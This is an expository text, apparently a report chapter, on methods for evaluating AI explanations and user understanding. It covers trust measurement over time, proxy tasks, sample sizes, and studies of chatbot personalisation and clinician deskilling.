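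Berry and Broadbent found that people who controlled the factory well tended to answer fewer questions correctly, which psychologists took as evidence of unconscious learning. *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995) offered a simpler explanation. Someone who reaches 9,000 tons can stay there, apart from random changes, by employing 900 workers every time. That person never finds out what happens at 3,000 tons with 1,200 workers, but the questions cover the whole range.

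Their first experiment, with 38 students, partly supported this. In the second block of 30 turns, students who hit the target more often had seen fewer different situations (a correlation of −0.40), and students who had seen more situations answered more questions correctly (0.37). The correlation between hitting the target and answering correctly was only −0.10, which could easily be chance. When Buchner and colleagues split the students into two groups, this correlation was −0.73 among 28 of them and +0.61 among the other ten, who had mostly learned either very little or a great deal. But the researchers used both scores to make the split, which probably exaggerates the contrast.

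Their second experiment gave the explanation less support. Seeing more of a system evidently isn't enough to understand it, since students whose target kept changing saw more situations than students with a fixed target (39.5 against 31.1 on average) but answered fewer of the 24 questions correctly (8.2 against 9.7).

A clinician may use an AI well on routine scans but have little idea how it handles unusual ones. A poor score on questions about unusual scans matters if the clinician will have to deal with them, but much less if a specialist always takes over. Evaluators should therefore ask about the situations users will face, including the AI's likely failures.

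### Feeling able to explain or predict

People tend to overestimate how well they understand the AI, so asking them can be misleading, although it would be much quicker. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the best-known demonstration of this tendency, by Rozenblit and Keil. They asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. People then explained step by step in writing how four of them worked, answered a test question on each and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

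People may overestimate their understanding partly because they confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Users may make the same confusion when they rate the satisfaction scale's statement about knowing how the tool works. People may also think they know what they could easily look up, and *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that this illusion will grow as search engines and AI make answers easier to get. An evaluator can reduce the overestimate by having users write an explanation before they rate themselves, though explaining may also teach them something.

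A more specific questionnaire doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) introduces six statements about whether users feel able to predict a system, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." In the study, 200 people saw 20 decisions by a simple program that judged the mood of restaurant reviews by adding up scores for individual words. Half of the decisions were wrong, including one that classified "Average food at best" as positive. The participants then predicted the program's decisions on new sentences and rated the six statements.

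How well people felt they could predict the program had a correlation of 0.05 with how well they actually predicted it. With 200 people, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.09 to 0.19, so the relation is weak at best. The six ratings agreed closely with one another, so the questionnaire measures something consistently, but that may not be understanding. In a statistical model that also accounted for trust, time spent and other factors, people who felt more able to predict the program did predict it somewhat better, and people who trusted it more predicted it worse. An evaluator with only the six ratings couldn't adjust for those other factors.

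People who saw an explanation that showed the importance of each word as a heatmap felt more able to predict the program's behavior than people who saw the same information as a bar chart, but their predictions were no more accurate.

Schuff and colleagues also added random noise to the word scores for some participants. Their predictions got worse, but they rated their ability to predict the program just as highly. They apparently didn't notice that the program had become less predictable, though each noisy version had only 25 users, so the study could have missed a modest drop in their ratings. The worse predictions don't show that these people understood the program less well, because even someone who knew its rule exactly couldn't predict random noise.

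In an earlier test with another 200 people, an imaginary program sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B, and people's ratings did follow how predictable the researchers had made it. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people in the review study relied on their own sense of each sentence's mood, which nobody could do with arbitrary shapes. Most real uses of AI are more like the reviews, because users have their own opinions about the case, as a sonographer does about an image. A prediction test therefore needs cases where the AI's answer differs from the one a sensible person would give. Otherwise, users can score well by solving the cases themselves, without knowing anything about the AI.

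### Using performance as a surrogate

In-depth testing of understanding is slow, so *Measures for explainable AI* proposes using performance as a proxy for understanding if the two match among 10 to 12 people. A sample of this size can reveal common misunderstandings. If one user in five holds a particular wrong belief, the chance that at least one of 12 people will hold it is $1 - 0.8^{12}$, or about 93%.

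Hoffman's team don't say how closely understanding has to match performance. A study of 12 people is too small to establish that one tracks the other. If the correlation in such a study is 0.7, the true value could be from about 0.2 to 0.9. If the true correlation is 0.5, the study has little more than one chance in three of detecting it, and the evaluator would need about 29 people for an 80% chance.

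Even a strong correlation between understanding and performance might not be enough to justify using performance as a surrogate for understanding. It would show that people who understand one version of the AI better also perform better with it. But evaluators mostly want a surrogate to compare versions, and a new version can improve performance without improving understanding. If an update raises the AI's accuracy from 80% to 90%, a user who always follows it improves by ten points without understanding it any better. An evaluator who relied on performance would wrongly conclude that the user's understanding had improved.

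Experienced sonographers may both read images better and spot the AI's weaknesses sooner. Understanding the AI would then correlate with performance even if it contributed nothing to their results, and a better explanation could improve understanding without changing performance. The relationship between understanding and performance may also vary with experience, as it seemed to in the sugar factory. If an update changes the kinds of errors the AI makes, users' mental models will be out of date immediately, but their performance may not drop until enough of the new errors occur.

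Hoffman's team also question whether performance reflects the quality of a user's mental model. They call for research on this and suggest comparing the mental models of the best and worst performers. This is a good way to find out what the best performers know, but leaving out everyone in the middle makes the link between performance and mental models look stronger than it is. The team are also wary of treating successful prediction of the AI as proof of a good mental model, partly because a user who can predict all its answers may not need the AI. That objection is weaker if users have to predict where the AI will fail, which is useful to know however good the AI is.

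A safer plan is to keep a short test of understanding in every later study, perhaps asking users for five predictions with reasons, including two about cases the AI gets wrong. The evaluator can then repeat the in-depth sessions whenever the AI, its explanations or the kind of user changes. Between those changes, users' performance is a reasonable substitute for measuring their understanding if the evaluator separately checks the cases where the AI is wrong, since users can't do well on those by copying it.

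## Deciding when to measure and how often

A trust rating or a test of understanding describes a user at one moment, so evaluators have to decide when to measure. *Measures for explainable AI* reports that researchers have typically measured trust once, after participants finish their tasks. It also says that existing trust scales, including its own, treat trust as a fixed state rather than a process.

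### What one reading misses

Suppose three users work through four blocks of cases and rate their trust in the AI from 1 to 5 after each block.

| User | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

The users have the same average but need different things. If the AI was equally reliable throughout, A started out too wary, and a better introduction might help the next user trust it sooner. B is losing trust in a system that is still as reliable as before, so the evaluator should find out why before B stops using it. C may have lost trust after a bad error in the second block and then partly regained it. If so, explaining that kind of error could make the next drop in trust smaller.

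A single rating at the end would distinguish A from B, but A and C would both look satisfied, and the evaluator would miss that C had nearly given up. The ratings also don't show who is right. If the AI got worse with every block, B noticed and A is at risk. To find out, the evaluator also needs the AI's accuracy in each block.

### A schedule for 60 cases

For a study with 60 cases in four blocks of 15, a reasonable schedule might look like this.

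| When | What the evaluator collects |
|---|---|
| Before users see the AI | Answers to ten cases without AI, and a rating of how far the user trusts AI in general |
| Throughout | Logs of first answers, final answers, checks and time |
| After cases 15, 30, 45 and 60 | One trust rating |
| At cases 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60 | A prediction of the AI's answer, with a reason |
| After case 60 | The full trust scale and a 20-minute interview |
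| Four weeks later | Answers to 15 new cases, five of them without AI |

The baseline shows where each user started. Without it, a skilled user looks the same as one who learned a lot.

Logging takes none of the user's time, and the evaluator can check the logs later. If trust drops between cases 15 and 30, the evaluator may find in the log that the user began overruling the AI right after an error at case 22.

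One trust item per block is enough to show whether trust is rising or falling. *Measures for explainable AI* suggests using selected items in this way and giving the full scale partway through and again at the end. In a study this short, the evaluator could probably give the full scale only at the end.

The predictions come close together at first because users probably learn fastest then. As in the short test of understanding described earlier, about two of the five should be cases the AI gets wrong. The evaluator should vary which case appears at each point. Otherwise, if the case at 40 were hard, users would seem to have forgotten what they had learned. A single prediction is weak evidence of what one person understands, but with 60 users the share who predict correctly at each point has a margin of error of at most 13 percentage points.

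The interview comes last because it is the measure most likely to change how users think. The later session shows what they remember, and the cases they handle without the AI give a first hint of whether their own skill has declined.

If a case takes a minute and a prediction with a reason takes two, the first session lasts about 100 minutes, which is a lot to ask of a working clinician. Tired users also give careless answers, and an evaluator could mistake their fatigue for falling trust. The easiest way to save time is to interview only 10 to 12 of the users. Giving the eight-item trust scale after every case would be too much, since each user would have to give 480 ratings.

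### Analysing repeated readings

Forty users who each give four ratings produce 160 numbers, but not 160 independent pieces of evidence, because a person who gives high ratings in one block tends to give them in the next. The usual solution is a mixed-effects model, which estimates an average pattern and lets each person depart from it:

$$\text{rating}_{ij} = (\beta_0 + u_i) + (\beta_1 + v_i)\,\text{block}_j + e_{ij}$$

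Here $\beta_0$ is the average starting level and $\beta_1$ is the average change per block. For person $i$, $u_i$ is the difference from the average starting level, $v_i$ is the difference from the average change, and $e_{ij}$ is what the other terms leave unexplained in block $j$.

The individual terms show changes that the average can hide. Users A and B together average exactly 3.5 in every block, so their $\beta_1$ is zero, even though A's trust rises by a point per block and B's falls by a point. The evaluator would see this only in the spread of $v_i$. A straight line also fits C's trust badly. The best line through 5, 2, 3, 4 falls by 0.2 per block, which hides both the drop and the recovery, so the model needs a separate term for what happens after an error.

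Repeated readings from the same people make it easier to detect change. If people's ratings in two blocks correlate at 0.6, then 40 people rated twice measure the average change as precisely as two separate groups of 100 people each.

### When asking changes the answer

Testing users' understanding of an AI can increase that understanding, because people learn from explaining a system even when someone else prompts them to. *Measures for explainable AI* recommends going back over a task to train new users. If an evaluator tests understanding five times, the participants may therefore come to know the AI better than ordinary users do.

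The evaluator can estimate this effect by including a comparison group that skips the probes. Half the users are randomly assigned to the full schedule and half to one without predictions, and everybody takes the same test at the end. If the test asks for 20 predictions and the study also compares users with and without explanations, the average scores might be as follows.

| | Probed | Unprobed | Effect of probing |
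|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 15 | 13 | +2 |
| Without explanations | 14 | 10 | +4 |
| Benefit of explanations | +1 | +3 | |

Probing helped everyone here, but it helped users without explanations most, because it made them work out what they would have learned from explanations. An evaluator who studied only the probed groups would conclude that explanations add one point, but three points is the better estimate for ordinary users, whom nobody probes.

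A study with an unprobed group needs more participants. Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation with 80% probability takes about 64 people in each group. If the evaluator probes only 12 of 60 users, an effect would have to be very large, about 0.9 standard deviations, to be detected with the same probability. In a small study, the evaluator may do better to probe users only at the end, although this won't show how their understanding developed.

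### How fast users learn

*Measures for explainable AI* reports an "interesting suggestion" from studies that used its measures, namely that users need fewer than ten cases to form a reasonable mental model and begin to trust an AI. If this is right, short studies are good enough for many purposes. But the article gives no data for it and doesn't say how good a "reasonable" mental model has to be.

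Ten cases are also too few to show users much of how an AI fails. If it is wrong on one case in ten, 39% of users will see no error in their first nine cases. If one kind of error occurs in 2% of cases, 83% won't see it. These users may well have a reasonable model of the AI's normal behaviour but not know when to distrust it. It is also unclear from the suggestion whether users' early models last, and whether they form as quickly for a language model that does many kinds of work as for a program that labels images. The schedule above tests part of this. If ten cases are enough, users should predict the AI about as well at case 10 as at case 60, including where it is wrong.

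In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (May 2026), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues tracked people's trust in an AI over 15 cases. They showed 418 people in the UK the AI's assessments of skin lesions, with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that mattered most. The session took 34 minutes on average. Participants received one of five introductions to the AI, the fullest of which showed that slightly distorting an image could greatly change the AI's output. They also saw one of five sets of cases, which differed in how well the AI performed. After each case, they rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy on sliders from 0 to 100.

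Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that participants' trust came closer to the AI's real performance as they worked through the cases. Average scores on a longer trust questionnaire also barely moved, from 3.93 out of 5 before the cases to 3.89 after them. But this is weak evidence that people don't learn. The most direct test is missing, because the statistical models that would have tracked calibration from case to case did not produce reliable estimates. Participants also never found out the correct diagnoses. They had to guess from the image and the AI's cues whether each prediction was right, which seems a poor basis for calibrating trust. An evaluator who wants to study learning has to give users feedback, at least if they would get it in real use.

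Ventura and colleagues also conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction they received. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how far trust during the task was from the AI's performance, and the introduction added about 3%. Part of this gap comes from how the measure is calculated. If everyone gave a trust rating of 70 whatever they saw, they would be 10 points off for a set on which the AI was 60% accurate and 30 points off for one on which it was 40% accurate. The set of cases would then explain all the variation, even though it had not affected anyone's rating. In the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction a further 5.4%, so the two were about equally important.

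The three sliders were nearly interchangeable, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.93. Asking one question instead of three would have lost little information, which supports using a single trust item per block. Because everyone rated every case, the study can't show whether repeated rating changed how people judged the AI.

### Five days of advice

Some effects take more than one session to appear. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply might pass a safety test, while the conversations together make the student steadily more dependent on the companion.

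*Tailored to you*, published by Google DeepMind researchers in September 2026, studied repeated chatbot use over five days. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, a second group's received a profile based on a survey participants had filled in beforehand, and the control group's had no personal information. Participants answered questions before the first session, after every session and at the end of the study.

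Most of the change came with repeated use, regardless of which chatbot people used. Ratings of closeness to the chatbot rose by about 0.15 points per session, and ratings of its competence and usefulness by about 0.14, with no significant difference between the groups. Researchers who gave everyone a personalised chatbot and compared the first day with the last could easily have attributed the whole rise to personalisation.

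The groups did differ in how willing they were to take the chatbot's advice, but the size of the difference depended on when it was measured. After the first session, people with the survey-based chatbot scored 0.39 points lower than the control group, and people with the memory-based one scored 0.34 lower. Willingness then rose in every group, and fastest in the survey group. Akbulut and colleagues say that the gap had narrowed considerably by the end. Their estimates imply that it had roughly halved for the survey group, to about 0.19, but shrunk by only a quarter for the memory group, whose rate of increase was not significantly different from the control group's. Measuring only on day one would therefore have overstated the lasting effect, while measuring only on day five would have missed the larger initial gap.

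Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may at first resent a chatbot that seems to know them. This can't fully explain the result, because the memory-based chatbot had nothing to remember on day one. It did have the same instructions on how to personalise its replies, and the researchers note that this difference in wording may be the cause.

In their ratings, all three groups reported increasingly intimate conversations, at similar rates. But when the researchers counted the personal details in people's logged messages, the count rose faster in the memory group, by about 0.1 extra details per session. The result is exploratory and the difference is small, but people may not notice that they are telling a chatbot more.

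The study had no group that went five days without a chatbot, so some of the rise in ratings could come from answering the same questions every day. About 10% of those who finished the first session dropped out before the last, and the analysis covers only people who completed all five. The drop-out rate was similar across groups, so it shouldn't bias the comparison between chatbots, but it may have inflated the overall rise in ratings because people who disliked the chatbot were probably more likely to leave.

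### Unaided skill over months

Using an AI for months could change what people can do without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI for spotting adenomas in late 2021. From then on, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others.

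| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

If the centres had started measuring only when the AI arrived, they would have compared the last two rows and concluded that it raised detection by about three percentage points. The baseline suggests that doctors found no more with the AI than before it arrived, and that they found less on days without it afterwards. Unaided detection fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

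It is much less certain that the AI caused the fall. The centres performed almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from the waiting list. These patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have hurried. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a summary for the American College of Gastroenterology, that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect detection. The largest falls were at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates, and unusually high figures tend to come down by themselves. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change.

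Adjusting for patients' age and sex left the result much the same. But in their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described it as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions. In one letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the job, which is dangerous only if hospitals allow the skills needed to work without AI to decay. They recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI as separate indicators and schedule regular practice with the AI off, which is sensible whoever is right about the cause.

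A Norwegian trial then tested what happens when the AI is taken away. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its rate before the AI.

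The two results may be compatible. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, so the loss might be real but temporary. There may also have been no loss in Poland, or the Norwegian trial may have missed one. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, and its measure excludes the smallest growths. On average, the inexperienced doctors' final phase came well over a year after their first, long enough for ordinary practice to hide some loss of skill. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year study with a similar difficulty. Among its 53 doctors, those with high detection rates kept improving without AI and the others showed no significant change, but some of that improvement would probably have come with experience anyway.

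To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to measure the same doctors' unaided performance before the AI is introduced, on AI-free days during the period of use, and after it is removed. They would also need to measure similar doctors who never use the AI, to show how much detection changes for other reasons. The four-week session in the schedule above can't replace this, because a user who has seen 60 cases has had little time to lose a skill.

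### When the AI changes during a study

The longer a study runs, the more likely it is that someone will update the AI. The simplest solution is to use the same version throughout, as Pedersen and colleagues did for more than three years. An evaluator testing a commercial language model may not be able to do this, because the supplier might withdraw the old version or change the model without announcing it. The evaluator should then record the version with every case where possible, and regularly run a fixed set of cases through the AI to catch unannounced changes.

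Evaluators should keep results from before and after an update separate. A trust rating of 4 might suit a version that is right 80% of the time and be too low for one that is right 95% of the time, so an average over both versions is a poor measure of whether trust suits either one. Comparing the two periods has the same weakness as the Polish study, because users also gain practice and the cases may change.

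If the evaluator controls the timing, it is better to stagger the update. In the 60-case study, a random half of the users could get the new version after case 15 and the rest after case 45. Between those points, both halves have had the same amount of practice but use different versions, so a difference between them is probably due to the update. After case 45, everyone has the new version, but one half has already used it for 30 cases, so comparing the halves shows whether users need time to adjust.

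When an update reaches everyone at once, the most useful extra measurement is to have users predict the system's answers on a few cases where the old and new versions disagree. Users who keep predicting the old version's answer have not noticed the change, which their trust ratings and scores may not show.

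## Designing a study of AI explanations

To test an AI's explanations, an evaluator has to choose a task and participants, decide how many participants and measures to include, and work out what the results could show. The convenient choices are often wrong, because the easiest task to run is rarely the one the AI will support, and the easiest people to recruit rarely do that job.

### The task

A proxy task stands in for the work people would really do with an AI. A common one in research on explanations is forward simulation, the kind of prediction test described earlier. Researchers have used it both to test understanding and to judge which explanations will help people make decisions, although these are different goals.

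Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether a proxy task can stand in for the actual task by using the same material in both. Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on each plate, getting six wrong. In the proxy task, participants knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision. In the actual task, they saw the AI's recommendation and made the decision themselves.

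Both tasks compared two kinds of explanation. One showed four other plates that the AI considered similar and left people to draw their own conclusion. The other listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Each participant who was given explanations saw examples for half the plates and ingredients for the other half. The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and kept 183 for the proxy task and 102 for the actual task. Of those 102, 65 saw explanations, 19 saw only recommendations and 18 had no AI.

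| | Proxy task | Actual decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that most people trusted more | Examples (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Explanation that most people preferred | Examples (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | Not reported | Examples 78%, ingredients 81% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | Examples 40%, ingredients 41% | Examples 63%, ingredients 48% |

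People's ratings favoured the examples in the proxy task. In the actual task, they trusted the ingredient lists more, even though they caught more of the AI's errors with the examples. The proxy scores did not show this difference in performance. A designer who relied on the proxy ratings would have chosen the more helpful explanation, but without sound evidence for the choice.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people have to study the explanation in the proxy task but can skip it when making a decision. A third study, of 11 people who thought aloud while doing the actual task, is consistent with this. Eight preferred the examples, as in the proxy task, perhaps because talking made them pay attention (a case of the reactivity discussed earlier).

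The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results, which makes the reversal fairly credible. Some of the other findings are weaker. Accuracy was 74% with explanations and 68% with recommendations alone, but the test of that difference seems to treat 2,016 answers from 84 people as if they came from 2,016 people. Participants would also have scored 75% by accepting every recommendation.

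Later work suggests that forward simulation is still useful for studying understanding if people have no other way to guess the answer. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify line charts that had no real-world meaning. Highlighting was meant to show which part of each chart the AI had used, and the researchers varied how much it overlapped with that part. People predicted less accurately when the overlap was 70% or 55% than when it was 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

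Even so, some people who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked which one the AI had used. People's ratings also tracked their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. Users of a real AI usually can't tell whether its explanations are correct. Evaluators often can't either, so they wouldn't know when to believe the ratings.

Some researchers now have language models predict the AI's answers, because studies with people are hard to scale up. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these language models can bypass the explanations. If a language model can work out the AI's answer from the case alone, its success doesn't show that the explanation would be informative to a person.

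### Making the task realistic

A study of AI explanations needs to match the actual task, how common the cases are in practice, and what counts as success. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues showed this in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) by revising an earlier experiment by Sérgio Jesus and others, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021). The same three professional analysts reviewed online purchases for fraud in both experiments.

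In the earlier experiment, half the purchases were fraudulent, and analysts could only accept or reject them. The analysts were faster but much less accurate with an AI's risk score than without it, and adding explanations restored much of the lost accuracy. In the revised experiment, the researchers used the real fraud rate of 15%, let analysts pass suspicious cases to a senior colleague, and measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions. They used 500 purchases for each condition. Three standard methods produced the explanations, each listing the six details that most affected the score.

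| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | "Sure" of decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% | 12% |
| Details and risk score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% | 24% |
| With TreeSHAP explanations | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% | 27% |
| With TreeInterpreter explanations | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% | 33% |
| With LIME explanations | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% | 36% |

This time the score made analysts faster and more accurate. The explanations made them slower overall and more confident, but didn't significantly change their accuracy or the revenue lost. Analysts using LIME were the most accurate and the most confident, but they also lost the most revenue. The differences in accuracy and revenue could be due to chance, but they show how the method that looks best can depend on the measure.

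Accuracy is a particularly poor measure here. An analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, better than in any of these conditions, and would catch no fraud at all. The revenue measure exposes this. It counts an honest purchase as worth four times its price, because the customer may return, and an approved fraud as a loss of three times its price. If all purchases cost the same, approving everything would lose

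$$\frac{0.15 \times 3}{0.85 \times 4} \approx 13\%$$

of the possible revenue, compared with 8.9% for the analysts with the risk score.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) cites the two experiments as an example of a slight change in setup leading to contrasting conclusions. However, the researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered. The analysts also saw the explanations only after finishing the other conditions, so practice may have affected the comparison.

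### The participants

To show that explanations help people do a job, a study needs participants who do that job. In *Top Ten Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems*, Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2022) object to evaluations that use only Mechanical Turk workers. They accept that students or members of the public can show how novices learn a task, but consider it "absolutely necessary" to include experienced operators as well.

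Practitioners know things that crowd workers don't, such as how often fraud occurs and which evidence is usually misleading, so they may need less from an explanation, or something different. In interviews after the experiment, the fraud analysts said they wanted to know how the highlighted details compared with their own past decisions, which crowd workers don't have.

Practitioners, however, are scarce and expensive. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports one researcher's account of recruiting law students for a study of legal work because practising lawyers cost too much. The fraud experiment used real experts, but only three. With 500 purchases per condition, it showed fairly precisely how those three worked, but gave little evidence of how much other analysts would differ.

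Participants' experience with AI matters as well as their experience of the job. Another of the researchers interviewed expected that a complete novice would gain little from generative AI but might succeed with it after six months of learning. An evaluator can measure experience with AI before the study and balance it across groups. Otherwise, if the group with explanations happens to include more people who already use AI well, the evaluator could wrongly attribute the effect of their skill to the explanations.

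A sensible study first tests with crowd workers whether people can read an explanation at all, then tests with practitioners whether it improves their work. The AI should be real by the second stage. About a third of the reliance studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated AI, which lets the evaluator control its errors but may not reproduce the errors users would face in practice.

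### The number of measures

Researchers can choose from many measures of AI explanations and rarely choose the same ones. Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024), in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, reviewed 73 papers that tested explanations with users. The papers measured 30 different things, and only 19 papers used an evaluation framework that appeared in another paper in the review. Even papers that shared a framework applied it differently.

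At a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, Timo Speith presented early results from a review of 160 publications, which together had proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explainable AI. Stumpf, Teso and Daly report in *Explainability in Focus* that many of these terms overlap or mean the same thing, so there are probably far fewer than 250 distinct ideas. One term can also cover several ideas. For example, "understanding" can mean understanding the explanation, the AI's output or the AI as a whole, and a user might understand the explanation without understanding the other two.

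Results are hard to compare when studies measure understanding differently. Suppose one team measures it with a rating and finds that heatmaps improve it, while another measures it with a prediction task and finds that they don't. The findings may conflict, or the teams may have measured different things. More studies of the same kind wouldn't show which is true. Replications could, but Stumpf and colleagues note that the field has few.

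An evaluator who measures as many outcomes as possible, so that at least one matches a measure in any other study, again faces the problem of false alarms. Even if explanations have no effect, ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive ($1 - 0.95^{10}$).

The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of conditions. The fraud experiment had seven conditions, which make 21 possible pairs. Comparing every pair on each of the nine measures in its main results table would take 189 tests. If nothing had any effect, about nine of those would be false positives at the usual 5% significance threshold. Amarasinghe and colleagues reduced this risk by setting out five hypotheses.

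When measures are correlated, the risk of at least one false positive is lower than the formula gives. Ten ratings that always agreed would amount to a single test, with a 5% risk, but they would also give no more information than one rating. For ten independent tests, a threshold of 0.5% would cut the chance of any false positive to about 5%, but the study would miss more real effects.

*Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems* (Hoffman, 2022) lists "too many dependent variables" among the signs of an over-designed study, along with long sessions, too many conditions and too many hypotheses. This warning is compatible with using several methods. An evaluator can collect a log, a prediction test and an interview, but use only one of them to judge whether the explanations worked.

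### The number of people

Researchers disagree most sharply about sample size. Klein and colleagues argue that testing a prototype can't require a long series of large, complex experiments, and they use the term "unnecessary rigor" for demands of laboratory research that don't suit such tests. Hoffman and colleagues recall a senior US official saying at a meeting that the military had lost enthusiasm for experiments because too many had cost too much, taken too long and produced data that were already out of date.

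They prefer small studies that each test a particular hypothesis. Their rule of thumb is that if a new technology shows no clear gain with ten participants, "something is very wrong with the system design". Whether the rule works depends on the size of the gain.

Suppose ten people work both with and without explanations, and the evaluator calculates each person's improvement. The standardised effect is the average improvement divided by the spread of the individual improvements. If the true effect is 0.5, the expected test statistic is

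$$0.5 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 1.58$$

but with ten people the statistic has to exceed about 2.26 to be significant at the 5% level. Allowing for random variation, the study has only about a 30% chance of getting there. Seven such studies in ten would miss an effect that many evaluators would be pleased to have.

A study with ten people reaches significance only if the observed effect is at least 2.26 / √10, or about 0.72. If the true effect is 0.5, every study that correctly detects it will overstate it by at least 43%.

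The study needs 34 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5. With ten people, it has that chance only if the true effect is about 1. The rule of thumb is therefore a reasonable screen for the large improvements that Hoffman and colleagues want. They say a work system should show "marked improvement", and quote a stakeholder who would reject a tool that didn't enable success on 85% of key tasks at first use. But using the rule would mean rejecting many modest improvements, and most explanations seem to offer no more than that. Detecting an effect of 0.09, the average in Haag's analysis of what explanations add to predictions, would take about 1,900 people in each of two groups.

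Hoffman and colleagues also describe a small study that worked well. Eighteen operators of an airborne radar system tried a redesigned workstation for about five hours, and the researchers compared their performance with archived results from the old one. The operators did notably better with the new workstation, although they had hundreds of hours of practice with the old one. The study had no random assignment, but the difference in practice would have favoured the old workstation, so it can't explain the improvement.

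Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) set out 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. They advise researchers to plan for a standardised effect of 0.3 to 0.4 when they have no better estimate, and to use a significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims about what AI causes. A study with two groups would then need roughly 170 to 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. They acknowledge that smaller teams may struggle to follow the guidelines, and that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

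An evaluator with few practitioners can often gain more by giving each of them more cases. Suppose explanations reduce sonographers' average error by three days, and the measured improvements vary between sonographers with a standard deviation of six days. The standardised effect is 0.5, so the study needs 34 sonographers. But part of that variation may be noise from testing each person on only a few images. If the true differences between people have a standard deviation of three days, then noise accounts for the other 27 of the 36 units of variance. Four times as many images would cut the noise to a quarter:

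$$\sqrt{9 + \tfrac{27}{4}} \approx 4.0 \text{ days}$$

The standardised effect rises to about 0.76, and 16 sonographers are enough. But more images can't remove the true differences between people, so a study with three analysts still has a sample of three people, however many purchases they review.

### The claim

How rigorous a study must be depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. To claim that sonographers made smaller errors with explanations, the evaluator needs a fair comparison with the same AI without explanations. Claiming that sonographers relied on the AI too much also requires a standard for how much they should have relied on it.

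Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best decision. Participants need to know the possible choices and outcomes, how the researchers will score each combination, and enough about how the AI's output relates to the truth to judge how likely each outcome is.

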